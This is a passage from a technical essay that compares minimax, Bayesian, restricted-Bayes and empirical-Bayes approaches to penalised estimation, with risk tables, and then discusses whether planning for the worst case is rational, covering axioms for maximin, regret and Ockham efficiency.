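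Results from three regimes don't show how badly the method can perform between or beyond them. Within each regime, Zhao drew one true relationship at random and ran 50 simulations with it, rather than searching for a hard case. The figures are therefore lower bounds on the worst case over any class that contains all three regimes.

The forecast error also includes noise that no method can predict, which makes the methods look more alike than they are. In the simplest regime, this noise contributes 0.5. With 100 curves, the best component rule had an error of 0.515 and the penalty had an error of about 0.524, a difference of under 2 per cent. After subtracting the noise, the penalty's excess error is about 60 per cent higher, although 50 simulations are too few to measure such small excesses precisely.

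Zhao also proves a rate of convergence and describes it as uniform over a class of smooth relationships. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error when the penalty strength is set from the sample size and the smoothness. It doesn't cover the cross-validated strength used in the simulations, and there is no matching lower bound. The proof bounds the random part of the error for one process at a time, so the claim of uniformity needs a further argument.

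### A checklist

- Write down the class, with a number for its bound.
- Name the loss, and whether the guarantee limits its average or its size with some probability.
- List the rival estimators.
- Separate exact values from limits, and limits from rates. Calculate the risk at the actual sample size if possible.
- List everything the method treats as known, including the noise variance, and check whether the theorem covers the way the user will choose the strength.
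- If the result is a limit, find out whether the truth stays fixed as the sample grows.
- Search for the worst truth, and publish where it is.

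## Comparing the minimax choice with Bayesian and average-case choices

If we plot a rule's risk against the truth, its worst-case risk is the highest point of the curve and its Bayes risk is the average height under some prior. To compare rules fairly, we would start with their full risk curves, then test each rule under priors it wasn't built for and at truths outside the class.

### Five rules for one bounded mean

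Take one measurement x of a mean θ that lies between −1 and 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and compare five rules:

- No penalty: the estimate is x.
- Ridge: the estimate is x/2, which has the smallest worst case of any linear rule.
- Minimax: the estimate is tanh(x), the posterior mean if θ is equally likely to be −1 or 1.
- Flat-prior mean: the estimate is the posterior mean if every value in the interval is equally likely.
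- Clipping: the estimate is x, or the nearer endpoint if x is outside the interval.

The flat-prior mean has the formula

x − [φ(1 − x) − φ(1 + x)]/[Φ(1 − x) − Φ(−1 − x)],

where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The rule shrinks heavily, turning a measurement of 1 into 0.28. Numerical integration gives these risks:

| Rule | θ = 0 | θ = ±0.5 | θ = ±1 | Average, flat prior | Worst case in class | θ = 3 |
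|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Minimax | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| Flat-prior mean | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 5.8 |
| Clipping | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4.0 |

The column for θ = ±1 also gives the Bayes risk under the prior with half its weight at each end. The flat-prior mean has a risk 38 per cent above the best possible if that prior is right, and the minimax rule has a risk 61 per cent above the best possible if the flat prior is right. The absolute increases are similar, at 0.17 and 0.15.

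Ridge is a decent compromise here. Its worst-case risk is only 0.05 above the minimax rule's, and its risk is lower whenever θ is within about 0.8 of zero. If θ can only be −1, 0 or 1, the minimax rule has a lower Bayes risk than ridge only when the prior probability of zero is below about 26 per cent.

The last column shows what happens if the bound is wrong. The minimax rule, the flat-prior mean and clipping can't give an estimate above 1, so at θ = 3 they miss by at least 2. Ridge also does badly, but its estimate still grows with the measurement. Of the five rules, the minimax rule has the smallest worst-case error within the class, but it is one of the worst if the class is too small.

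For wider intervals the minimax rule seldom has a simple formula, and Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026) compute it numerically in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on a grid of possible truths and finds the posterior mean for those weights. It then simulates a measurement at each truth, increases the weight most where the squared error is largest, and repeats. The weights averaged over all rounds approximate the least favourable prior. For limits m between 1 and 4, the resulting rule has a worst-case risk 6 to 18 per cent below that of the best linear rule, with the largest gain at m = 1.6. Computing the rule on a personal computer took 45 seconds for m = 1.6 and about two hours for m = 3.

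They applied the rule to the problem that Armstrong and colleagues studied, combining a possibly biased estimate with an unbiased one. In this case, both were estimates of an economy's response to a shock. The combined estimate was close to the unbiased one in all four of their data sets.

### A penalised estimate is a posterior mode

Every penalty with a suitable shape has a matching prior. With noise variance 1, the posterior density at t after observing x is proportional to π(t)exp(−(x − t)²/2), where π is the prior density. The peak of this density, the posterior mode, is the t that minimises

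(x − t)² − 2 log π(t).

A penalty P(t) matches a prior density proportional to exp(−P(t)/2), as long as that function has a finite integral. The quadratic penalty λt² matches a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. The absolute-value penalty 2a|t| matches the Laplace prior with density (a/2)exp(−a|t|), and the resulting posterior mode is given by soft thresholding at a.

But the posterior mean, not the posterior mode, has the lowest Bayes risk under squared error. For a Gaussian prior the two are equal, so ridge regression is optimal on average under its own prior. For other priors they can differ greatly. In the table above, clipping is the posterior mode for the flat prior, and its average risk under that prior is almost twice that of the posterior mean. Clipping also has a higher risk than the minimax rule at every true value in the interval.

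The lasso's penalty has the same problem. Suppose θ really does come from a Laplace prior with a = 1, which has variance 2. The Bayes risks are:

| Rule | Bayes risk |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.632 |
| Best ridge rule, 2x/3 | 0.667 |
| Soft thresholding at its best threshold, about 0.71 | 0.671 |
| Soft thresholding at 1, the posterior mode | 0.706 |

The lasso estimate is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior on the coefficients. But ridge has lower average squared error than the lasso under that prior, so the Bayesian interpretation doesn't justify using the lasso for that loss.

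Rémi Gribonval proved in 2011 that with Gaussian noise, every posterior mean is also a penalised estimate, minimising the squared misfit plus some penalty, though that penalty generally isn't −2 log π. For example, the rule tanh(x) is the posterior mean for a two-point prior, but its penalty is smooth.

### The lasso's prior and the horseshoe

The Laplace prior describes a sparse vector poorly because one parameter, a, controls both how tightly the prior holds small effects near zero and how much it shrinks large ones. If a is large enough to suppress the noise, the posterior mean also shifts every large measurement towards zero by about a.

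The horseshoe prior separates the two jobs. It gives each effect its own random scale:

θᵢ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ²sᵢ²,

where τ is an overall scale shared by all the effects and sᵢ is the absolute value of a draw from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces very large values. If τ = 1, the shrinkage factor τ²sᵢ²/(1 + τ²sᵢ²) has a U-shaped density with peaks at 0 and 1, which is where the name comes from. Most effects get either heavy shrinkage or almost none. Far from zero the density of θᵢ falls like 1/θᵢ², so the posterior mean moves a very large measurement x by only about 2/x. A measurement of 10 moves by about 0.2.

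A penalised fit cannot use the horseshoe prior directly, because the prior's density is infinite at zero and so the posterior mode is zero whatever the data are. The posterior mean is still a good estimate.

The priors differ in how closely their posteriors concentrate around a sparse truth. Suppose that none of a thousand schools has an effect, and set the Laplace parameter to √(2 log n), or 3.72. The posterior mode, which is soft thresholding, then has a total squared error of about 0.02. But a random draw from the posterior lies at an average squared distance of about 140 from the truth, because each of the thousand effects keeps a posterior spread of about 0.37. The posterior therefore greatly overstates the remaining uncertainty, even though its mode is very accurate.

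Ismaël Castillo, Johannes Schmidt-Hieber and Aad van der Vaart proved in 2015 that this problem remains as the number of means grows. With a of order √(log n), nearly all of the lasso's posterior lies at a squared distance of at least order n/log n from a vector of zeros, whereas the minimax risk with k non-zero effects is of order k log(n/k). Stéphanie van der Pas, Bas Kleijn and van der Vaart had shown in 2014 that the horseshoe posterior concentrates at the minimax rate, up to a constant, if τ suits k. This condition is another form of the need for a bound, since a user who doesn't know k has to estimate τ or give it a prior too.

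### The best average under a cap on the worst case

In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise between trusting a prior and ignoring it. *Restricted Bayes* estimation picks the rule with the lowest Bayes risk among those whose worst case stays below a cap. In the description in *Erich Leo Lehmann* (2012), the cap is the minimax risk plus an amount that the statistician chooses. For a prior π₀ and a cap C, the problem is to

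minimise r(π₀, δ) subject to R(θ, δ) ≤ C for every θ,

where r is the Bayes risk and R is the risk. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, use Hodges and Lehmann's equivalent form, in which π₀ is right except for a fraction ε of the probability, and the rest can go anywhere. The most damaging place for the rest is the truth where δ has its highest risk, so the rule minimises

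(1 − ε) r(π₀, δ) + ε × (worst-case risk of δ).

A larger ε corresponds to a lower cap.

For one measurement x with noise variance 1, no bound on θ and a standard Gaussian prior π₀, the posterior mean is x/2, and its risk is unbounded. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a simple fix, which halves measurements up to 2a in size and moves larger ones toward zero by only a. Its penalty is t² for |t| ≤ a and 2a|t| − a² beyond that, which is Huber's loss applied to the estimate instead of the residual. With a = 0.8, a measurement of 5 becomes 4.2 instead of 2.5. The rule's average risk under the prior is 0.556, compared with 0.5 for the posterior mean, and its worst-case risk is 1.64.

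The exact restricted Bayes rule does slightly better. Koenker and Gu compute it by convex optimisation, and it is the posterior mean under a prior that adds separate points of probability to π₀. Their results for two priors, with averages from simulated data, are:

| ε | Average, Gaussian prior | Worst case | Average, prior on ±2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (posterior mean) | 0.50 | infinite | 0.27 | infinite |
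| 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.95 | 0.31 | 2.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.64 | 0.34 | 2.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 1.25 |

The first few per cent of distrust reduce the worst case most for a given increase in average risk. With the Gaussian prior, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 increases the average risk by 6 per cent and lowers the worst case from unbounded to 1.95. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the average risk by 13 per cent and lowers the worst case by only 15 per cent.

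Suppose π₀ puts all its weight on zero. If the contamination can change the distribution of the measurements in any way, and not only the distribution of θ, the solution is soft thresholding, as in the lasso, and its worst case is finite. The absolute-value penalty is thus a natural choice for someone who expects no effect but wants to limit the error if that expectation is wrong. This seems a better justification for the penalty than the Laplace prior.

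### The worst case over a set of priors

Experts can often agree on a few facts about a prior without agreeing on the whole of it. Γ-minimax, which Herbert Robbins proposed in 1951, collects all the priors that fit those facts into a set Γ and chooses the rule δ that minimises

max over π in Γ of r(π, δ).

As Vimalajeewa and colleagues note, the Γ-minimax rule is the ordinary minimax rule if the set Γ contains every prior, and the Bayes rule if it contains only one. In restricted Bayes, Γ contains every mixture of π₀ with a fraction ε of any other prior. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) defines Γ by a finite list of limits on prior averages, such as the probability that a quantity lies in a given interval.

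Limits of this kind can make ridge regression exactly optimal. For the ten schools, let Γ contain every prior under which ‖θ‖² averages at most 10. Ridge regression with penalty strength 1 has a risk of 2.5 + ‖θ‖²/4, so its Bayes risk is at most 5 under every prior in Γ. Under one of those priors, the effects are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and no estimator has a Bayes risk below 5. Ridge regression with strength 1 is therefore Γ-minimax among all estimators, linear or not.

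A firm limit of 10 on ‖θ‖² excluded part of this Gaussian prior, which left a gap of up to 11 per cent between the penalty's worst case and the minimax risk. Limiting only the average of ‖θ‖² admits the whole prior and closes the gap, but the guarantee is weaker. Γ also contains the prior that gives ‖θ‖² a 1 per cent chance of being 1000 and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty's Bayes risk under that prior is still 5, but its risk is 252.5 when ‖θ‖² is 1000. A Γ-minimax guarantee doesn't limit the risk at a particular θ unless Γ contains a prior with all its weight on that θ.

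Vimalajeewa and colleagues apply the idea to wavelet coefficients when the statistician knows a limit on the signal's total energy. They use a class of contaminated priors to derive simple shrinkage rules for each scale. They report from simulations that these rules are particularly suitable when the signal is weak relative to the noise.

### Estimating the prior from the data

With many unknowns of the same kind, the data contain information about the prior itself. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior and then use it as if it were known. Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and Straw in Haystacks*, do this for sparse vectors, with a prior that makes each effect exactly zero with probability 1 − w and otherwise draws it from a density γ. They choose the w that maximises

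Σ log[(1 − w)φ(xᵢ) + w g(xᵢ)],

where g is the density of a measurement whose effect comes from γ. This is the log-probability of the data after averaging over the unknown effects. Each estimate is then the posterior median, which is exactly zero for measurements below a threshold that depends on w. If most measurements look like noise, w is small and the threshold is high.

The density γ needs tails at least as heavy as those of the Laplace distribution. A Gaussian γ would shrink large effects in proportion to their size, so the risk would again be unbounded.

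Although the method starts from a prior, its guarantee is a worst-case one. For squared error and vectors with at most k non-zero effects out of n, Johnstone and Silverman proved that the total risk is at most

C₁ × 2k log(n/k) + C₂(log n)³,

for large n and small k/n, where C₁ and C₂ depend on γ but not on k. The method therefore reaches the minimax rate without knowing k, except for extremely sparse vectors. They also proved that the average risk per effect stays below a fixed limit for every vector, sparse or not. As a numerical bound the theorem says little about a thousand schools, where (log n)³ is 330, more than three times the 2k log(n/k) of 92 for ten effects.

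The simulations are more informative about problems of that size. Each used a thousand means, of which 5, 50 or 500 had the same non-zero value. The following are average total squared errors over 100 data sets, with the non-zero means in random positions:

| Method | 5 means of 3 | 5 of 7 | 50 of 3 | 50 of 7 | 500 of 3 | 500 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes, posterior median | 36 | 8 | 214 | 73 | 857 | 658 |
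| Empirical Bayes, posterior mean | 34 | 11 | 201 | 85 | 860 | 708 |
| Soft threshold from unbiased risk estimate | 38 | 43 | 202 | 210 | 829 | 835 |
| False discovery rate, q = 0.1 | 40 | 13 | 280 | 102 | 1149 | 644 |
| Soft threshold √(2 log n) | 42 | 76 | 417 | 746 | 4156 | 7413 |

Empirical Bayes is the best or close to the best in every column, whereas each of the other methods does much worse in at least one. The fixed threshold is the most extreme case, since with 500 large effects its risk is more than seven times the raw measurements' risk of 1000.

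The posterior median had a lower squared error than the posterior mean in nine of the twelve settings that Johnstone and Silverman report. This is consistent with the optimality of the posterior mean, which holds on average over effects drawn from the prior. In each setting, the non-zero effects all had the same value, so no Laplace density describes them.

Koenker and Gu estimate the whole prior instead of assuming a shape for γ. When the true prior was standard Gaussian, their rule's average risk was about 0.57 with 100 measurements and 0.51 with 1000, compared with 0.50 when the prior is known. They then apply the restricted Bayes cap to the estimated prior to guard against the few effects it does not account for.

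### Ridge, lasso and pre-testing on average

A researcher who doesn't need a worst-case guarantee may want the penalty with the lowest average error over the many parameters in one application. Abadie and Kasy (2017) study this problem in *The Risk of Machine Learning* for ridge, lasso and pre-testing, which here means hard thresholding. They show how the ranking of the three depends on simple features of the data-generating process.

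The features that matter most are how many effects are close to zero and how clearly the others stand out. For instance, suppose a thousand effects come from a standard Gaussian distribution and the noise variance is 1. The best ridge penalty has a total risk of 500 and the best soft threshold has 595. Pre-testing has a risk of 1000 at every threshold, the same as using no penalty, because given a measurement x, the true effect has a distribution centred on x/2, so its expected squared distance from 0 is the same as from x.

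When only ten of the thousand effects were non-zero, as in the earlier comparison of thresholds, soft thresholding did best for moderate effects and hard thresholding did best for very large ones. So ridge suits problems with many modest effects, pre-testing suits those with a few very large effects, and the lasso suits the cases in between.

Abadie and Kasy also show that when there are many parameters, choosing the strength by cross-validation or Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives a risk uniformly close to that of the best strength. For example, the total risk of James–Stein shrinkage can exceed that of the best ridge penalty by at most 20 per cent of the raw measurements' risk for ten schools, but by at most 0.2 per cent of it for a thousand.

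### What no convex penalty can reach

If the statistician knows the exact distribution of the coefficients, the posterior mean is the best estimate on average, but it can be hard to compute in a large regression. Convex penalties are the practical alternative. Tan, Yang and Rush (2026), in *Spectral Dependence of Convex Regularization*, ask how good the best convex penalty can be. They consider only penalties that apply the same convex function to each coefficient and sum the results. They average over the noise, the known distribution of the coefficients and a random rotation of the predictors, and let the numbers of observations and coefficients grow in proportion.

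They prove that no convex penalty has a lower limiting risk than a particular message-passing algorithm, which estimates the coefficients repeatedly, using their known distribution at each step. A convex penalty can match the algorithm's risk if and only if the coefficients plus Gaussian noise of a certain variance have a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards.

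The case of a single measurement shows where this condition comes from. Under a convex penalty, the estimate changes by no more than the measurement does. With noise variance 1, the slope of the posterior mean is 1 plus the second derivative of log f, where f is the density of the measurements. The slope is therefore at most 1 everywhere exactly when f is log-concave.

If θ is equally likely to be −2 or 2, the posterior mean is 2 tanh(2x), whose slope at zero is 4. The best convex penalty gives an estimate that is almost exactly the measurement x clipped at ±2. The Bayes risk of this estimate is 0.50, compared with 0.80 for the best ridge penalty and 0.27 for the posterior mean. If the two values are −1 and 1, the posterior mean is tanh(x), whose slope never exceeds 1, so a convex penalty can reproduce it exactly.

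The design of the regression also limits what a penalty can achieve. Tan and colleagues give an example with 800 observations, 800 Gaussian coefficients with variance 1, and noise variance 0.25. If the data measure every direction equally well, ridge regression has a risk of 0.20 per coefficient. If the squared singular values of X are 0.25 in half the directions and 1.75 in the other half, their average is unchanged but the risk rises to 0.31. No other estimator has a lower average risk in either case, because ridge with a penalty matched to these variances is the posterior mean. Tan and colleagues prove that equal measurement gives the lowest bound among designs with the same average squared singular value.

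### Worst-case rules inside Bayesian software

*Optimal Recovery Meets Bayesian Learning* (Verbii, 2026) tests worst-case methods inside published Bayesian systems. Optimal recovery is a theory of estimating a function when the function and the measurement errors have known size limits, and the errors can be the worst those limits allow. A common Bayesian counterpart is Gaussian process regression, which puts a Gaussian prior on functions. When estimating the function at a single point, the posterior mean with the right penalty strength also has the smallest worst-case error. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about how to choose that strength.

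One experiment compared a worst-case and a Bayesian choice of penalty strength for solving a differential equation from noisy data. The worst-case method was Morozov's discrepancy principle, which chooses the strength at which the misfit is closest to the known size of the noise. The Bayesian method, a standard one, chooses the strength that makes the data most probable. With five noisy data sets at each of five noise levels, Morozov's rule had the lower error in 20 of the 25 cases, and its median error at each level was at most 19 per cent above that of an oracle with access to the test data. Over two grids, the relative variation in its error between data sets was also about one-sixth that of the Bayesian method.

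Morozov's rule had an advantage, though, because it used the known noise level and the Bayesian method didn't. Verbii attributes the result to this extra information. At the highest noise level, the two methods had the same median error. The averages are only over the noise in one equation, so they don't show how the rules would rank on other problems.

The results were the opposite for prediction intervals on tabular data. When new cases came from the same distribution as the old ones, split-conformal prediction scored better than the worst-case intervals on width and coverage combined. Split-conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. When the input distribution shifted, the worst-case intervals kept their coverage on every data set, but in most comparisons they were so wide that their combined score was worse than even that of a constant interval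 that ignored the inputs.

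## Whether it is rational to plan for the worst case

The comparisons so far show how much average performance one gives up for a worst-case guarantee. Statisticians, economists and philosophers disagree about whether this sacrifice is rational. Defenders of the minimax criterion argue that there is often no prior worth trusting, that a guarantee is useful to readers with different beliefs, and that the criterion follows from reasonable axioms.

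### Doing without a prior

Wald's reason for using minimax was that it seems reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter" (quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*). Defining a class for the ten schools requires only a bound, whereas a full prior assigns a probability to every combination of ten effects, and few people could write down one they would defend.

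The obvious objection is that choosing a class amounts to choosing a prior. A limit of 10 on ‖θ‖² leads to the same ridge penalty as a Gaussian prior under which ‖θ‖² averages 10. The limit is also strange if taken literally as a belief, because it rules out a value of 10.1 but protects fully against 9.9. The exact minimax rule is the best rule under a least favourable prior, and that prior can be as odd as the one for a proportion, which depends on the sample size.

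Defenders can answer that a bound requires much weaker assumptions than a prior. Someone who accepts the limit of 10 doesn't have to say whether large effects are likely, or whether they occur in one school or in all of them. This is a good answer when the bound comes from knowledge of the subject, such as the results of earlier programmes. But a bound chosen because it gives a convenient penalty is no better justified than a prior chosen for the same reason.

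### One guarantee for many readers

Readers of a published estimate have different priors. Suppose a sceptic is sure that the tutoring programme does nothing, while an enthusiast is sure that ‖θ‖² is 10. If the statistician uses strength 9, the sceptic expects a loss of 0.1 and the enthusiast expects 8.2. With strength 1, they expect 2.5 and 5 respectively, and no reader whose prior stays within the class expects more than 5.

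The drawback is that the criterion ignores everything except the worst truth. Suppose the limit is 30.4 and the only options are strengths 0 and 1:

| Strength | Risk at ‖θ‖² = 0 | 10 | 20 | 30.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10.1 |

The minimax choice is to use no penalty, because the worst-case risk is then 10 rather than 10.1. This gives up a possible reduction in risk of 7.5 to avoid a possible increase of 0.1. Even if 0 and 30.4 were the only possible values, using no penalty would give the lower average risk only if the probability of 30.4 were above 98.7 per cent.

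The short list of options causes part of the problem. If every strength is available, the minimax choice is about 0.33, with a worst-case risk of 7.5 and a risk of 5.7 if the programme does nothing. This is much more sensible, although strength 1 still has a lower risk whenever ‖θ‖² is below about 17. Restricted Bayes and Γ-minimax rules are compromises for people who find that extra risk unacceptable.

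Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine the same objection for payoffs, where the worst-case rule is called maximin. John Milnor gave axioms in 1954 that lead to this rule. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms still lead to maximin when different states of the world have different possible payoffs, as long as the ranges overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, the axioms also allow the decision maker to ignore those states. For example, suppose every option pays at most 1 if there is an earthquake and at least 5 otherwise. One option pays 1 in an earthquake and 5 otherwise, and another pays 0.9 and 10. Maximin selects the first because it pays 0.1 more in an earthquake, but Milnor's axioms also allow choosing the second.

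Another reply is to make extreme scenarios count for less. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, build on a criterion by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in which an imaginary opponent may change the probabilities but pays for moving them away from a reference model. The value of an option is the smallest value, over all distributions p, of

expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the model),

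where λ measures how much the decision maker distrusts the model. Their example compares a sure payoff of 7/12, about 0.583, with a risky option that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. At λ = 1 the opponent lowers the probability of success to 0.46, and the risky option is worth 0.584, just above the sure payoff. As λ grows without limit its value falls to zero, and the criterion becomes maximin over every possible distribution. Fudenberg and Mudekereza describe someone who decides this way as "excessively concerned about misspecification". Their own addition is a charge for complicated worst cases, which can tip the choice in this example towards the sure payoff. The softer criterion is easier to defend than plain maximin, but the user has to choose λ, and that choice is as personal as the choice of a bound.

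### Axioms for maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler's argument starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if the bet is right. Many people are indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer any bet on urn A to any bet on urn B. No single prior fits these preferences, because black and red would both need a probability below one half in urn B, and their probabilities must sum to one.

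A set of priors does fit them. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the lowest expected winnings are $40 for either colour, compared with $50 for urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler ask which general principles would lead someone to rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. Most of their axioms are standard:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
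- It has no sudden jumps.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- The person isn't indifferent between all options.

The other two concern mixtures, in which a coin toss decides which of two bets will pay. The usual independence axiom requires that if f is better than g, mixing each with the same third option h always preserves the order. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same prospects in every state. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

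Urn B shows the reason for weakening independence. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and red is a hedge, because it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Under full independence, this mixture would be no better than the red bet alone. The weaker axiom applies only to mixtures with a constant option, which can't provide a hedge, so it allows hedging to be valuable.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors produce it by the maximin rule. The ranking determines the set uniquely. They say that if the set consists of all the distributions possible in a statistical problem, the axioms imply Wald's criterion.

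However, the axioms don't determine how large the set of priors should be. A Bayesian with a single prior satisfies all of them, so they show that maximin is coherent but don't require anyone to use it over a whole class. Uncertainty aversion is also open to challenge. Someone who may bet on either colour can toss a coin to choose, which gives a one-half chance of winning with urn B and removes the reason to prefer urn A. The reply is that the coin toss helps only if both bets are available. A person offered only the bet on black cannot hedge, and a statistician is usually in that position, because there is one truth and no offsetting bet.

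### Regret and irrelevant options

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed, is less preoccupied with truths where every option does badly. It has a different problem, which appears if we set the limit on ‖θ‖² for the ten schools to 64:

| Strength | Largest regret if only 0 and 1 are available | Largest regret if 9 is also available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 9 | – | 41.9 |

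When only strengths 0 and 1 are available, the criterion selects 0. Adding strength 9 changes the choice to 1, even though strength 9 has by far the largest regret and nobody would use it. Strength 9 affects the choice only because it would have been nearly perfect if the programme did nothing, which increases the regret of using no penalty (strength 0). Worst-case risk doesn't have this problem, because the worst case of one strength doesn't depend on which others are available.

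The reversal violates a condition named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, which says that an option chosen from a large set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. *Decisions Under Ignorance* gives the example of a diner who violates the condition by ordering chocolate cake from a menu of chocolate cake, lemon cake and ice cream, then switching to lemon cake on hearing that the ice cream has run out.

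Such a switch can be reasonable if the menu carries information. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* discusses research on animals whose apparently irrational choices may be good strategies because the presence or absence of an option indicates something about their surroundings. That justification doesn't apply here, because we learn nothing about the schools from which penalty strengths the software offers. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, accepts the violations and uses them to define when a decision maker perceives ambiguity.

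A more practical solution is to measure regret against a fixed oracle instead of the best option on the menu. If the oracle is the best possible quadratic strength for the actual ‖θ‖², strengths 0 and 1 have largest regrets of 10 and 9.85, whether or not strength 9 is on the menu. The choice then depends on the oracle, so the statistician should name it and explain why it is a relevant comparison.

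### Worst cases and new evidence

Worst-case rules can also conflict with learning. For the single mean between −1 and 1, measured with noise variance 1, the minimax rule chosen before the measurement is tanh(x). A measurement of 2 then gives an estimate of 0.96. But if the statistician waits until after the measurement to choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case loss, the answer is 0, because the squared error of 0.96 is 3.86 if the mean is −1, while that of 0 is never more than 1. The answer is 0 for every other measurement too, because the set of all priors on the interval includes priors that put all their probability on a single value, and no evidence can change those.

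In Wald's theory, the statistician avoids this by choosing the whole rule before seeing the data and then keeping to it. This is consistent because the guarantee applies to the whole rule. But the statistician must then follow a plan that would fail the same criterion if it were applied again after the data arrive.

Smaller sets of priors don't always remove the conflict. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and a person must choose between two bets on a ball drawn at random. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. A bet on "red or yellow" could have a probability as low as 1/3, so maximin favours the first bet. Now suppose the person learns that the ball isn't yellow. The probability of black could be 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3, so maximin now favours the second bet. If the ball had been yellow,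 both bets would have won. The person therefore chooses the first bet despite knowing that maximin wouldn't favour it once they learned whether the ball was yellow.

One repair is to enlarge the set of priors until the plan and the later choice agree. Here the enlarged set combines every possible probability of yellow with every possible probability of black among the remaining balls. The lowest probability of winning the first bet then falls from 2/3 to 0, and the person prefers the second bet from the start. But the enlarged set includes priors under which fewer than 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, so this consistency requires ignoring a known fact.

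Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which each hypothesis can be a set of distributions, applies maximin within each hypothesis but puts an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. A planner that simply assumed the worst about everything could never rule out having a stroke in the next few seconds. An infra-Bayesian planner can learn from experience to rely on a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke. It then assumes the worst only about what nobody could learn. For example, if a machine prints digits, and every second digit is 0 while the others follow no detectable pattern, the planner learns to expect the zeros and guards against the worst in the other digits.

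This is the best reply to the charge that worst-case reasoning ignores evidence, but it still needs priors, because the hypotheses need weights. With little data, people can also disagree a lot about what is learnable. The reply's defenders point out that they assume less about the world than an average-case theorist does. They assume that the world has some simple regularities a planner can exploit, but not that it is simple as a whole.

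### Ockham's razor and changes of mind

Penalties usually favour simple hypotheses. A Bayesian can defend this preference by giving simple hypotheses a higher prior probability, but that assumes the world is probably simple. Some philosophers have used worst-case arguments to avoid that assumption.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, consider a scientist who must eventually settle on the true theory, whichever it is. Data arrive in stages and may reveal effects. An effect can take arbitrarily long to appear, but once found it never disappears. In curve fitting, for example, data that rule out every straight line reveal a second-order effect, and data that rule out every quadratic reveal a third-order one. The complexity of a theory is the greatest number of theory changes that the data can force before the scientist settles on it. A linear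 law therefore has complexity 0, a quadratic 1 and a cubic 2.

The main loss is the number of retractions, meaning the times that the scientist drops an earlier conclusion. Suppose the data look linear so far but the truth is cubic:

| First answer | Answers that nature can force | Retractions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear, quadratic, cubic | 2 |
| Cubic | Cubic, linear, quadratic, cubic | 3 |

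The scientist who starts with the cubic law has the right answer but can still do worse. If the data keep looking linear, this scientist must eventually switch to the linear law, or the method would never find the truth in a linear world. The higher-order effects can then appear one at a time.

When there is no limit on the degree of the curve, every method has an infinite worst case, so an ordinary minimax comparison cannot separate them. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson instead compare worst cases within each level of complexity, much as Deswarte and Lecué compared estimators on balls of every size. They prove that, among logically consistent methods that converge to the truth, a method is never less efficient than a rival at any level if and only if the scientist using it follows two rules. The scientist must never assert anything but the uniquely simplest theory that fits the data, though suspending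 judgement is allowed, and must keep that theory for as long as it remains the simplest. The theorem assumes that each theory corresponds to exactly one set of effects, and it excludes problems in which some chains of theory changes end early while others continue.

If the loss also includes the times of retractions, there is a reason to return to the simplest theory after straying from it, because it is better to make a retraction early if nature can force it anyway. Counting errors makes less difference because, except in the simplest worlds, nature can force any convergent method to make arbitrarily many errors.

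Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also allow random strategies, and prove that randomising doesn't improve the worst case, whether the loss is the expected number of retractions or the total of all drops in the probability of giving an answer. Randomising does help in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random has a better worst case than one who always plays rock. But in the worst case for a scientist, the next effect still appears only after a convergent method gives the current theory with a probability close to 1. Tossing a fair coin at each stage to decide between the simplest theory and no answer does worse, because it causes an average of a quarter of a retraction per stage after the first.

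Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that avoiding changes of mind is more than a convenience, because a method that reverses course more than it has to is less closely connected to the truth. Even if we accept this, the theorem doesn't make the simplest theory more probable, and a scientist who starts with the cubic may never have to retract it if the effects appear soon enough.

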